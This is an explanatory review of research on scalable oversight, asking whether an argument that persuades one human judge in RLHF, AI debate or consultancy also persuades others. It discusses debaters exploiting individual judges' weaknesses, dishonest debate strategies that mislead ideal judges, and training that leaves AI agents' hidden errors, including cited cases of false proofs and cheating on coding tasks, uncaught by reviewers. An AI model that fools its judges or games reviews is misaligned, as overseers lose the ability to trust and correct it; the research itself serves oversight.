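# Does an argument that convinces one human judge convince the others?

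## Why it matters whether judges are persuaded by the same arguments

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot easily check. In several proposed solutions, an AI system produces an answer or an argument, a person decides whether it is convincing, and that decision becomes a reward used to train the system. Often one person decides each case. If people generally find the same arguments convincing, one person's verdict is a fair guide to what others would have decided. Otherwise, the system may learn mostly what convinces its particular judge.

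The judge is whoever decides which argument or answer is better, usually a person. A language model that decides in a person's place is an AI judge.

### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or human-feedback training, turns people's ratings into a model's behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It had four steps:

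1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them.
2. The model produced between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them.
3. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number: the higher the number, the more a rater should like the response.
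4. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

In the last step, a reward model replaces the human raters and pools their preferences into one score for each response. The researchers fit the scores so that the difference between two responses, r(A) − r(B), equals the log odds that a rater prefers A to B. If 70% of ratings favour A, the fitted difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The result is the same whether every rater picks A seven times in ten or seven raters in ten always pick A and the other three always pick B. The formula includes the prompt and the response but not the rater, so a settled disagreement between people has the same effect on the scores as noise.

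To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, although their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target where people disagree, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

Checking the finished model raises a related problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) warns that if the raters who supplied the training data also grade the result, good grades show only that the model has fitted those raters. It also warns that training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they label. One remedy is a held-out judge, who grades the finished model but takes no part in training it. Replacing the human raters with AI ones does not remove the problem, because machine labels can also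 be brittle or exploitable, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out.

### Debate and consultancy

Human ratings work as a reward only if the rater can recognise a good answer. For questions where the rater cannot, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two AI systems. Each system answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. When debate is used as a training method, the winner receives the reward.

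Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, the debater for Bali wins. The debate leaves out almost everything one could say about either place, but Irving and colleagues argue that this does no harm when both debaters are skilled. A debater with a stronger line of argument would have used it, so the line the judge sees is evidence about all the others.

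The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It treats this claim as empirical but supports it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. Alone, H can settle only problems that are easy to compute. If one debater may supply evidence x, H can settle any problem whose solution is easy to check. If two debaters alternate, the first can win if there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a further move, and so on, ending with H accepting. With perfect play, such debates can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

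This argument assumes a single judge, H, which is harmless when H is a correct algorithm, since any two correct algorithms agree. Human judges may disagree, and Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, or giving more weight to the better ones. They also expected human time to run short, so they proposed that most debates be decided by a reward model trained to predict the judge's verdict.

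Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and the judge questions the expert before choosing between that answer and its rival. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst-case version of human-feedback training. In both, a person must assess a source that knows more than they do, with no opponent to point out what the source omits. Ordinary training may produce misleading answers as a side effect, whereas consultancy gives the expert a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Debate experiments normally assign the sides too, although the 2018 proposal allowed both debaters to defend the same answer.

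### One verdict per case

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) say in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier debate experiments relied on a single judge per case. Some of those experiments did collect several people's verdicts on the same question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), for example, each of 21 judges received 47 questions from a shared pool of 47. But one person still decided each debate, and the main result is an average over all the verdicts.

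Average accuracy doesn't show whether judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that each judge is right 80% of the time. If they all fail on the same fifth of the questions, a second judge would add nothing, but if each fails on a different fifth, a vote among three of them would correct most of the mistakes.

The usual measure of persuasiveness is also limited to a particular judge. Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness by win rate, the share of cases in which the judge picks a debater's answer, and they write it as a function of the two debaters and the judge. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right.

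### Four kinds of persuasive argument

Transfer is the degree to which an argument that persuades one judge also persuades another judge who had no influence on which argument was chosen. It is separate from truth, and both true and false arguments can transfer or fail to transfer.

An argument can persuade everyone and be true. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe an informal debate about how fast a quantum computer could solve a well-known type of logic problem. One expert gave an honest answer and the other invented a fast algorithm. The judge who took part and the several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest expert. (The question had no proven answer, so "true" here means what both experts actually believed.)

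An argument can also persuade every judge and be false. In OpenAI's debate experiments in late 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used physics puzzles that confuse even clever and attentive judges. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and judges must decide what happens to the water level when the ice melts. A debater could plausibly argue that the trapped air takes up room below the waterline, so the level must fall once the air escapes. A whole group of judges who accepted this argument would be making the same mistake, because the level stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that weight of water.

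Some true arguments persuade only some people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) mentions the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. A judge who doubts that masks work may accept a good argument for this claim at once, while one who firmly believes in masks may mistake the same argument for an attack on masks and reject it.

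Finally, a false argument can persuade only some judges. Carro and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. That person is more likely to accept a false account in which American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Anyone who remembers Concorde has a reason to doubt it.

Suppose an overseer shows all four arguments to ten judges and sees only their votes. The mask argument and the aircraft argument split the group, so the overseer knows that some judges are wrong, but not which ones. The quantum argument and the ice-cube argument each win ten to none, so the overseer can't tell from the votes which is true and which is false. Comparing judges can therefore expose arguments that work only on some people, but finding an error that all the judges share requires something else, such as a measurement or an opposing debater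 who can explain displacement to people who have never thought about it.

### Three ways in which judges can differ

"People respond differently to arguments" can mean at least three things. People may differ in how easily they are persuaded, in which direction an argument moves them, or in which of several arguments moves them most. The invented figures below show how far X and Y, two arguments for the same conclusion, shift four judges' beliefs on a 100-point scale.

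| Judge | Argument X | Argument Y | Difference from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +20 | +10 | |
| Ben | +6 | +3 | Amount |
| Carla | −3 | −8 | Direction |
| Dev | +4 | +12 | Order |

Ben is harder to persuade than Ana, but argument X persuades both of them more than argument Y does. A system that chooses arguments to persuade Ana will therefore also choose the more persuasive ones for Ben. Carla ranks the two arguments as Ana does, but both make her less inclined to accept the conclusion. Dev moves in the same direction as Ana but responds more to Y, so a system trained on Ana's verdicts would give him the argument that persuades him less.

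Only Carla and Dev provide evidence of judge-specific persuasion, the part of an argument's effect that depends on the match between the argument and the judge. The gap between Ben and Ana is not evidence of it, however large. A finding that older or less confident people are easier to persuade, for example, is about how much people are persuaded, and everyone could still prefer the same arguments.

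Judges can reach different verdicts even when an argument moves them equally, because a verdict also depends on where the judge started. If two judges start at 45 and 20 on the scale and an argument moves each of them up by 10 points, only the first crosses the midpoint and changes sides. This may partly explain the aircraft example, since the person who has never heard of Concorde starts out closer to the false conclusion. To tell whether judges differ in their starting beliefs or in how much the argument moved them, an experimenter has to record what they believed beforehand.

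### What Irving and Askell asked about judges

Irving and Askell wrote their article to recruit social scientists, arguing that nobody knew whether people were good enough judges for debate to work. They thought debate would help a strong judge reach conclusions the judge couldn't reach alone but would make a weak judge's biases worse, because "once the judge is fixed", debaters learn either to help that judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

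Most of their seven research questions were about differences in skill. They asked how well people judge without training, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether good judges in one field are also good in another, and whether training helps. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" modeled on the superforecasters, who were amateurs that predicted world events better than their peers year after year. The other questions were about which topics people judge best, which rules make a debate easier to judge, and how several judges might work together.

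Irving and Askell suggested identifying good judges by comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time, or of experts. The comparison with other judges favours conformity, so the one person who saw through the ice-cube argument would score badly on it. Irving and Askell did say that researchers would need an independent source of truth to find out whether any of these ways of identifying good judges works.

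For groups of judges, they cited Condorcet's jury theorem. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 35%. The judges have to be independent because a vote can't correct a misconception that all three share. In one of their own debates, the layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. From that verdict alone, nobody could tell whether most lay readers would have made the same mistake.

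Judges can also disagree without any of them making an error. Irving and Askell expected people and cultures to go on disagreeing about which actions are good even after ideal reflection. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, list biased judgement and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. They describe the cognitive and social properties of these judgements as "strikingly under-examined".

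## Theory: what choosing arguments for one judge does to the others

An AI system that learns from a judge's verdicts produces many candidate arguments, and training favors the ones that persuade that judge. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how well arguments selected this way persuade other judges, though real judges are more complicated.

### A model of one argument and two judges

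Suppose that an argument moves a judge by the amount t + b + x. The first part, t, is the judge's response to how sound the argument is, so it tracks the truth. The second, b, comes from a weakness that all judges share, such as the intuition that misleads people about melting ice. The last, x, comes from something particular to that judge, such as a gap in their knowledge or a fondness for historical examples. Across arguments, each part follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, and the three parts are independent.

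Two judges, A and B, who hear the same argument share its t and b, but each has a separate x. The correlation between their responses is therefore

r = (var t + var b) / (var t + var b + var x)

where var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. This correlation is the model's version of transfer. It is close to 1 when judges have few peculiarities and close to 0 when peculiarities drive most of their responses.

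Suppose a system generates n arguments and keeps the one that moves A most. A's gain is how much further this argument moves A than an average one does, and B's expected gain is r times A's gain. B is expected to gain less because the argument moves A partly through t and b, which also work on B, and partly through A's own x, which does not. On average, t and b account for a fraction r of A's gain.

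If all three variances are 1, r is 2/3. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A's responses have a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, so A's gain is 1.54 × 1.73 = 2.67, and B's is two-thirds of that, 1.78. The difference of 0.89 is persuasion specific to A. B's gain is made up of 0.89 from t and 0.89 from b, so half of it is unrelated to truth.

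*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this effect as one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone optimises for it. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get tall players who are worse at basketball than you would expect from their height.

The correlation between judges doesn't show how much of the persuasion comes from truth. With var x still at 1 and r at 2/3, the gain in t is 1.78 if t has a variance of 2 and b has none, but zero if the variances of t and b are swapped. An experimenter who measured only how well arguments carry over from A to B would get the same result in both cases.

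### What a panel removes and what it leaves

A system could instead keep the argument with the highest average response from a panel of k judges. The judges' peculiarities then partly cancel out, and the variance of the average x falls to 1/k. The table again uses ten candidate arguments and variances of 1.

| What selects the argument | Gain in t | Gain in b | Gain for a new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
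| One judge | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Three judges | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| A very large panel | 1.09 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| Truth alone, with no b or x | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |

Three judges provide about 60% of the improvement in t that an unlimited panel would. But the gain in b rises by exactly as much as the gain in t, because a panel that no longer responds to x responds more strongly to everything its members have in common. Choosing arguments that persuade a panel therefore also favours falsehoods that persuade everyone. The argument the panel chooses persuades a new judge more than the most truthful argument would (2.18 against 1.54), so success with a new judge isn't a reliable sign that the selection worked.

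The panel still helps. When one judge selects, the winning argument has a below-average t about 16% of the time, and with a very large panel this falls to 9%. How much the panel helps depends on the variance of x. If the variance is 8 instead of 1, the correlation between judges drops to 0.2, and moving from one judge to a very large panel more than doubles the gain in t, from 0.49 to 1.09. If the variance is 0.1, the judges agree closely and the panel adds almost nothing.

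### Where the model is too kind

In this model more selection always helps, because choosing from a hundred arguments instead of ten raises t as well as b and x. This follows from the bell curves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves a general version for what it calls the benign case. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, then optimising the flawed measure also improves the goal.

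In the training experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), however, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model's score increased. If the score were just the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a case the paper considers, the true reward would rise whenever the score did. So either the errors had a different distribution or a different form of Goodhart's law was involved.

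A small change to the illustration produces a similar fall. Suppose that one argument in a hundred contains a trick that adds 10 points to its effect on every judge and is unrelated to truth. With ten candidates, the trick is usually absent, and the average gain in t is about 0.80. With a hundred candidates, at least one usually contains the trick, and that argument wins almost regardless of its other qualities. The average gain in t falls to about 0.63, compared with 1.45 without the trick. Using a panel of judges does not help, because the trick works on all of them.

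### Condorcet's theorem and judges who err together

Panels often vote, and the usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which Irving and Askell cited. It assumes that one of two options is correct and that voters choose independently, each with the same probability of being right. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches one if that probability is above one half, and zero if it is below.

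If five judges decide independently and each is right 65% of the time, exactly three are right in 33.6% of cases, exactly four in 31.2% and all five in 11.6%, so the majority is right about 76% of the time. With twenty-five such judges, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right in 32% of cases and a majority of twenty-five in 15%.

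Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say the independence premise is notoriously violated and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Using premises they consider easier to defend, they prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

Suppose that every judge is wrong about the same quarter of cases and that judges err independently on the rest. To be right 65% of the time overall, each judge must be right about roughly 87% of the rest. A majority of five judges is then right 74% of the time, close to the 76% that the theorem gives. But no panel, however large, can exceed 75%, because all its members are wrong about that quarter.

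Cases that fool every judge make unanimous verdicts less reliable. If all errors were independent, a 5–0 verdict would be right 96% of the time, but with these cases included it is right only 59% of the time. Split verdicts are right 96% of the time, because the judges disagree only on cases where some of them see the answer. An overseer who accepted every 5–0 verdict and rechecked the 3–2 verdicts would therefore be rechecking the more reliable ones. The overseer might notice that the judges are unanimous in 62% of cases, when independent judges of the same accuracy would be unanimous in 12%. But easy questions also produce unanimity, so the high rate is not a clear warning.

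*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule in terms of everything the voters have in common in a given case, such as their training or the framing of the question. As the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that these shared factors make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that probability is a quarter. If the shared factors only make cases harder and leave each voter with, say, a 55% chance of being right, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

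According to *Odds Law*, the vote share of a group of n voters also fluctuates as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, where γ is the correlation between two members' votes. In the example γ is about 0.62, so by this measure five judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and a larger group can't exceed the equivalent of 1.6.

Researchers have measured such correlations for AI systems. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used correlations between openly available models from different families to calculate how often a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents would be wrong if each agent were right 80% of the time. The majority's error rate would be between about 4% and 18%, which is 21% to 90% of a single agent's 20%. People's errors could be more or less correlated than those of AI agents.

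Judges may also err together because they all see the same material. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that Condorcet's independence requires the jurors' votes to have no common cause that comes after the facts of the case. Jurors do have one, the evidence they all observe. The same applies to ten people who read one debate transcript. If the honest debater forgot the decisive point, none of the ten sees it, and a larger panel only gives a more reliable reading of a misleading transcript. Holding a separate debate for each judge would remove some of this dependence, but not the part that comes from intuitions the judges share.

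Most jury theorems require voters to be competent and independent, and Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between these requirements. The quarter of cases that fool everybody illustrates it. Averaged over all cases, the judges are competent, at 65%, but they tend to err on the same cases. Within the easy cases and within the misleading ones, their errors are independent, but on the misleading ones the judges are not competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is a product of unjustified premises, but that the greater reliability of larger groups is not.

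### When truth wins before an ideal judge

Voting cannot correct an error that the judges share, but debate is supposed to help because an opponent can point the error out. Whether this works depends on how the judge behaves, and mathematical studies of debate have to make assumptions about that.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, assume a nearly perfect judge. In their main model, feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the debate is about some quantity that depends on them. Both debaters know all the features. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, N each. The judge knows in advance how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each new feature, but will look at only 2N of them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief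 wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, since an opponent could expose a lie and the judge could check it.

If the answer depends on N features or fewer, truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1, the debate can end with the largest possible error, and for some questions the average error is one half on a scale from 0 to 1. Kovařík and Carey construct questions of this sort that resemble failures in ordinary arguments:

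- **Unfair questions.** A claim is true only if four unlikely facts all hold, and each debater may reveal three. The honest debater reveals three of the facts while the other talks about something irrelevant. The judge never hears the fourth and goes on doubting the claim.
- **Unstable debates.** The answer depends on whether the number of true facts is odd or even, so each new fact reverses it. A judge who expects no more true facts swings confidently from one side to the other and ends up with whoever spoke last.
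- **Distracting evidence.** The dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest one has to spend a turn explaining the solution, and a series of such problems can use up the judge's patience.

These judges have no biases and are all alike. Any two who hear the same 2N features reach exactly the same belief, so a debate that leads one judge to the wrong answer does the same to every other judge. Judges can therefore share an error without sharing a psychological weakness, because they all run out of time at the same point. Adding more of these judges would not help, but a single judge who heard one more feature from each side might get the answer right.

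Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate without an answer key by reversing the order of speaking. If speaking last brings a large advantage, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. They also find that debate does better under some conditions, such as when later features matter less and less, so that the result is approximately right long before the judge has heard everything.

Another favourable case is a debate in which each argument is a separate piece of evidence. Each argument moves the judge's belief, expressed as log odds, up or down by the argument's strength, whatever the judge believed before. For example, an argument that is four times as likely to be available if the claim is true as if it is false would move a judge who gave the claim a 40% chance to 73%, and one who gave it 10% to 31%. Their verdicts differ, but both would rank the argument in the same place among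 others. In this setting, different starting beliefs never produce judge-specific persuasion, which requires judges to disagree about how strong the evidence is.

Real judges do disagree about that, and Kovařík and Carey leave the matter to future work. They suggest representing a biased judge as starting from the wrong probabilities, and they mention that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, like a bug in software. They recommend treating the judge as a setting that fixes the rules and payoffs instead of as a player. On that view, replacing the judge changes the game, and a debater's best strategy for one judge may not be the best for another.

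### The human as an oracle

Work in the tradition of complexity theory simplifies the judge further by treating human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any question but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which one debater reports, step by step, how a long computation would go. The other can challenge any step, and the judge consults the oracle about that step alone. A person then needs to answer only a few questions about a process far too long to follow.

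According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgement as a black box of this kind. A model with only one oracle cannot represent two judges who are persuaded by different arguments. If the oracle's answers also define what is correct, the model cannot represent an error that judges share either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows for the person carrying out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often that happens and how often a check passes a false claim, and anyone who applies the method has to supply both figures.

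Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and works at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to add human error to the oracle model in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He models the human as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. If H errs at random, a protocol can ask the same question several times and average out the noise. If H is systematically wrong about a question, repeating it gives the same wrong answer, so the protocol has to find different questions that avoid the problem.

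Whether the judge-specific error x is random or systematic depends on who answers. If a different, randomly chosen person answers each time, x is random noise and averages out over enough repetitions, while b remains. If the same person answers every time, x is as systematic as b, so a debater trained against one fixed judge can learn to exploit both.

Irving proposes assuming that H is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.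 An argument that depends on a single human judgement loses, because Bob can mark that judgement and reverse it.

"A fraction ε of all questions" has to refer to some collection of questions, and Irving points out that the choice of collection matters a great deal. People may correctly answer 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the human, and they may steer towards strange ones that fall mostly within the remaining 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then be weak evidence of safety. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

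In a comment on the article, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide on the size of ε. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with the human ones. Dai also doubted whether useful arguments would survive the rule. Suppose that the oracle always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and that the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice would lose even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

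Irving replied that there were roughly two options. One is to put more effort into some of the questions, for instance by giving a more expert team more time, and check how often the ordinary answers are wrong. This works only where extra effort improves the answers, and it misses any error that the better team also makes, so the estimate of ε is likely to be too low. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then reduce it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance for error that still lets the system make progress, which may be smaller than the one the developers need. Irving did not address the example of the computer programs.

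Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that the theory needed a much more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing questions too hard for them. A single ε counts those mistakes, which may be close to random, in the same way as errors that manipulation produces in a direction someone has chosen.

Two later papers also require arguments to tolerate some wrong answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use one AI system instead of two debaters and show that a person can verify its work with a few spot checks, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. They suggest creating this tolerance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. In the model above, taking the majority answer removes errors from x but not from b.

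Li and colleagues add a debate rule that requires arguments to tolerate some errors. In their example, Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. If she says that 66 of 99 papers do, the claim is false only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong, so Bob would then have at least a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. If she says that 50 of 99 do, a single wrong paper overturns the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rule lets Bob win at once by showing that the argument is this fragile. After Bob picks a paper, the debate can continue in the same way about its contents until a person judges one small claim. With three such levels, Bob has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each run, so a few hundred runs will almost certainly expose it. Checking everything would take nearly a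 million judgements.

The protection works well against scattered errors, because people who misjudge only the odd paper are unlikely to make 17 mistakes in the same direction. But if 17 of the papers use a statistical method that nearly everyone misunderstands, one shared misconception can produce all 17 mistakes. Bob may pick one of those papers and still lose, because the person at the bottom of the debate has the same misconception and the protocol counts that person's answer as the truth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which introduced the protocol that Li and colleagues improved on, lists systematic errors in human input as an open problem.

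### Mistakes that survive review

In the models so far, human error is a given. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training changes which errors people encounter. It examines plans to have AI agents do AI safety research while people review the results, and assumes the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. It focuses on tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

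When people approve or reject an agent's work, training discourages the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 90 are ordinary and 10 are well hidden. Reviewers catch 90% of the ordinary ones and 10% of the hidden ones, and training eliminates whatever they catch. After one round, 9 of each remain. After two rounds, about 1 ordinary mistake and 8 hidden ones remain. The work now has 9 mistakes instead of 100, but the reviewers, who caught 82% of the mistakes at the start, would catch only 18% of those that remain. Anyone who relied on their original success rate would be far too confident. Real training could be worse, since it may also reward the agent for making new hidden mistakes.

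This gives a reason to expect the problem Irving raised about ε, because human error rates on ordinary work don't apply to work that has been through such a filter. Whether another reviewer would help depends on why the 8 mistakes are hidden. A held-out judge will find about 7 of them if only the first reviewer has trouble seeing them, but if everyone does, the held-out judge will find about 1 and the review will look like a success. Bowkis and colleagues expect at least some shared difficulty, since they list biases that human reviewers have in common among the reasons separate pieces of research may be wrong together. In their example, ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, so a reader who counts them as ten independent findings will be much too sure that the model is safe.

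They also object that existing oversight methods, including debate, assume that a single human can judge each small subtask clearly and correctly, but some subtasks will remain hard enough that experts disagree about them. They still think breaking a problem down is worthwhile as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

One reply is that science has always had shared errors and has corrected many of them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then the theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues accept this reply for fields where a wrong idea soon fails a test. They doubt that it helps when the error is judging a dangerous AI system to be safe, because the correction might come only after someone has deployed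 the system.

Their case rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. The faults they cite in existing models, such as false proofs and cheating on impossible coding tasks, show that models make errors that look like success, but they acknowledge that many of these are still fairly easy to catch. To study errors that are harder to catch, they propose giving non-experts tasks that an expert can check. Researchers would then know the right answers and could see which mistakes the non-experts miss.

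## Survey experiments: the same message shown to many different people

How well an argument chosen to persuade one judge works on another depends on how much of its effect is specific to the first judge. That has to be measured, because theory can't predict it. Political scientists have come closest to measuring it on a large scale, by showing the same advertisements and articles to thousands of people with opposing views. Their experiments mostly concern opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong, so they provide evidence about whether persuasion transfers but almost none about whether it favours the truth.

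### How the experiments work

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns each respondent to see either a message or a control, such as an unrelated advertisement. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' average answers is an estimate of the message's average effect. Researchers can make the same comparison separately among Democrats and Republicans to see whether the message affects them differently. But nobody sees both the message and the control, so researchers can't tell how much the message changed any one person's answers.

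Differences in a message's effect between subgroups are much harder to measure than its average effect. Suppose N people take part, half of them see the message, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the estimated average effect, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, is 2σ/√N. If the respondents divide equally into two parties, each party's estimate uses half as many people, and the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is 4σ/√N. Measuring this difference as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people.

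The differences are also usually smaller than the effects themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1σ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 3,100 people. To detect a difference of 0.05σ between the parties, they need about 50,000. Finding out whether the parties prefer different messages takes just as many people, because the second message replaces the control and researchers test whether the first message's advantage over it differs by party.

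### Advertisements in a presidential campaign

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested a common explanation for the small average effects found in persuasion experiments, which is that a message strongly persuades some people but puts others off, so the effects largely cancel out. The team ran 59 experiments over 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign, with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. Each week, a representative sample watched one or two current advertisements or, in the control group, an advertisement for car insurance. Respondents then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote.

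On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and people in closely fought states responded about as much as people elsewhere. Advertisements shown during the general election seemed to move ratings by 0.12 points more than those shown during the primaries, but that difference could have been due to chance. The same advertisement worked about equally well when the researchers tested it in different weeks.

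The experiments also suggest why earlier research might have exaggerated the differences. Results varied a lot from week to week, as expected with samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people. If journals had published only the statistically significant ones, readers would have seen a large negative effect in May, a large positive one in October and two more negative ones. They could easily have invented a theory about which advertisements work when.

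Democrats' ratings moved 0.035 points more than Republicans', with a standard error of 0.035. The result is compatible with no difference, but also with Democrats moving 0.10 points more, about twice the average effect. Coppock and colleagues found a clearer difference when they separated the advertisements by the side they favoured. The table gives the average effect on ratings, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean that people moved in the intended direction.

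| Respondents | Pro-Democratic advertisements | Pro-Republican advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.106 (0.027) | −0.026 (0.049) |
| Independents | 0.070 (0.068) | 0.012 (0.087) |
| Republicans | 0.039 (0.036) | 0.048 (0.039) |

Democrats responded to their own side's advertisements but apparently not to the other side's, while Republicans responded about equally to both. This matters for debate, where a judge chooses between arguments for opposite conclusions. Two judges might agree about which pro-Clinton advertisement is best but disagree about whether it is more convincing than a pro-Trump one.

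The researchers also estimated how much the true effects varied after allowing for sampling error. The effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments. When the researchers divided respondents by party and by whether they lived in a closely fought state, it rose to 0.15, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the subgroup effects were all equal. For voting intentions, the standard deviation was 2 percentage points both across experiments and across subgroups, and the subgroup test did not reject equality.

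Coppock and colleagues call all of this variation small, and it is small for a campaign, since even an unusually effective advertisement would move ratings by only about a third of a point. But the variation between subgroups is three times the average effect. This second comparison is the relevant one for whether different people respond to the same advertisements, and it suggests that their responses could still differ considerably.

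### Persuasion in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues more broadly that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, they change their minds in the same direction and by about the same amount. For example, an argument for immigration makes both supporters and opponents of immigration slightly more favourable to it. On a graph, the two sides' average opinions would form parallel lines, far apart.

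In the book, Coppock argues mainly against backlash, the idea that evidence against people's views makes them hold those views more firmly. Backlash would make many people like Carla, the imaginary judge introduced earlier who moved away from the conclusion that the arguments supported. Coppock gives up the strong form of the book's thesis, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, because a large enough experiment will always find some difference. Coppock defends the weak form, that information never moves different groups in opposite directions.

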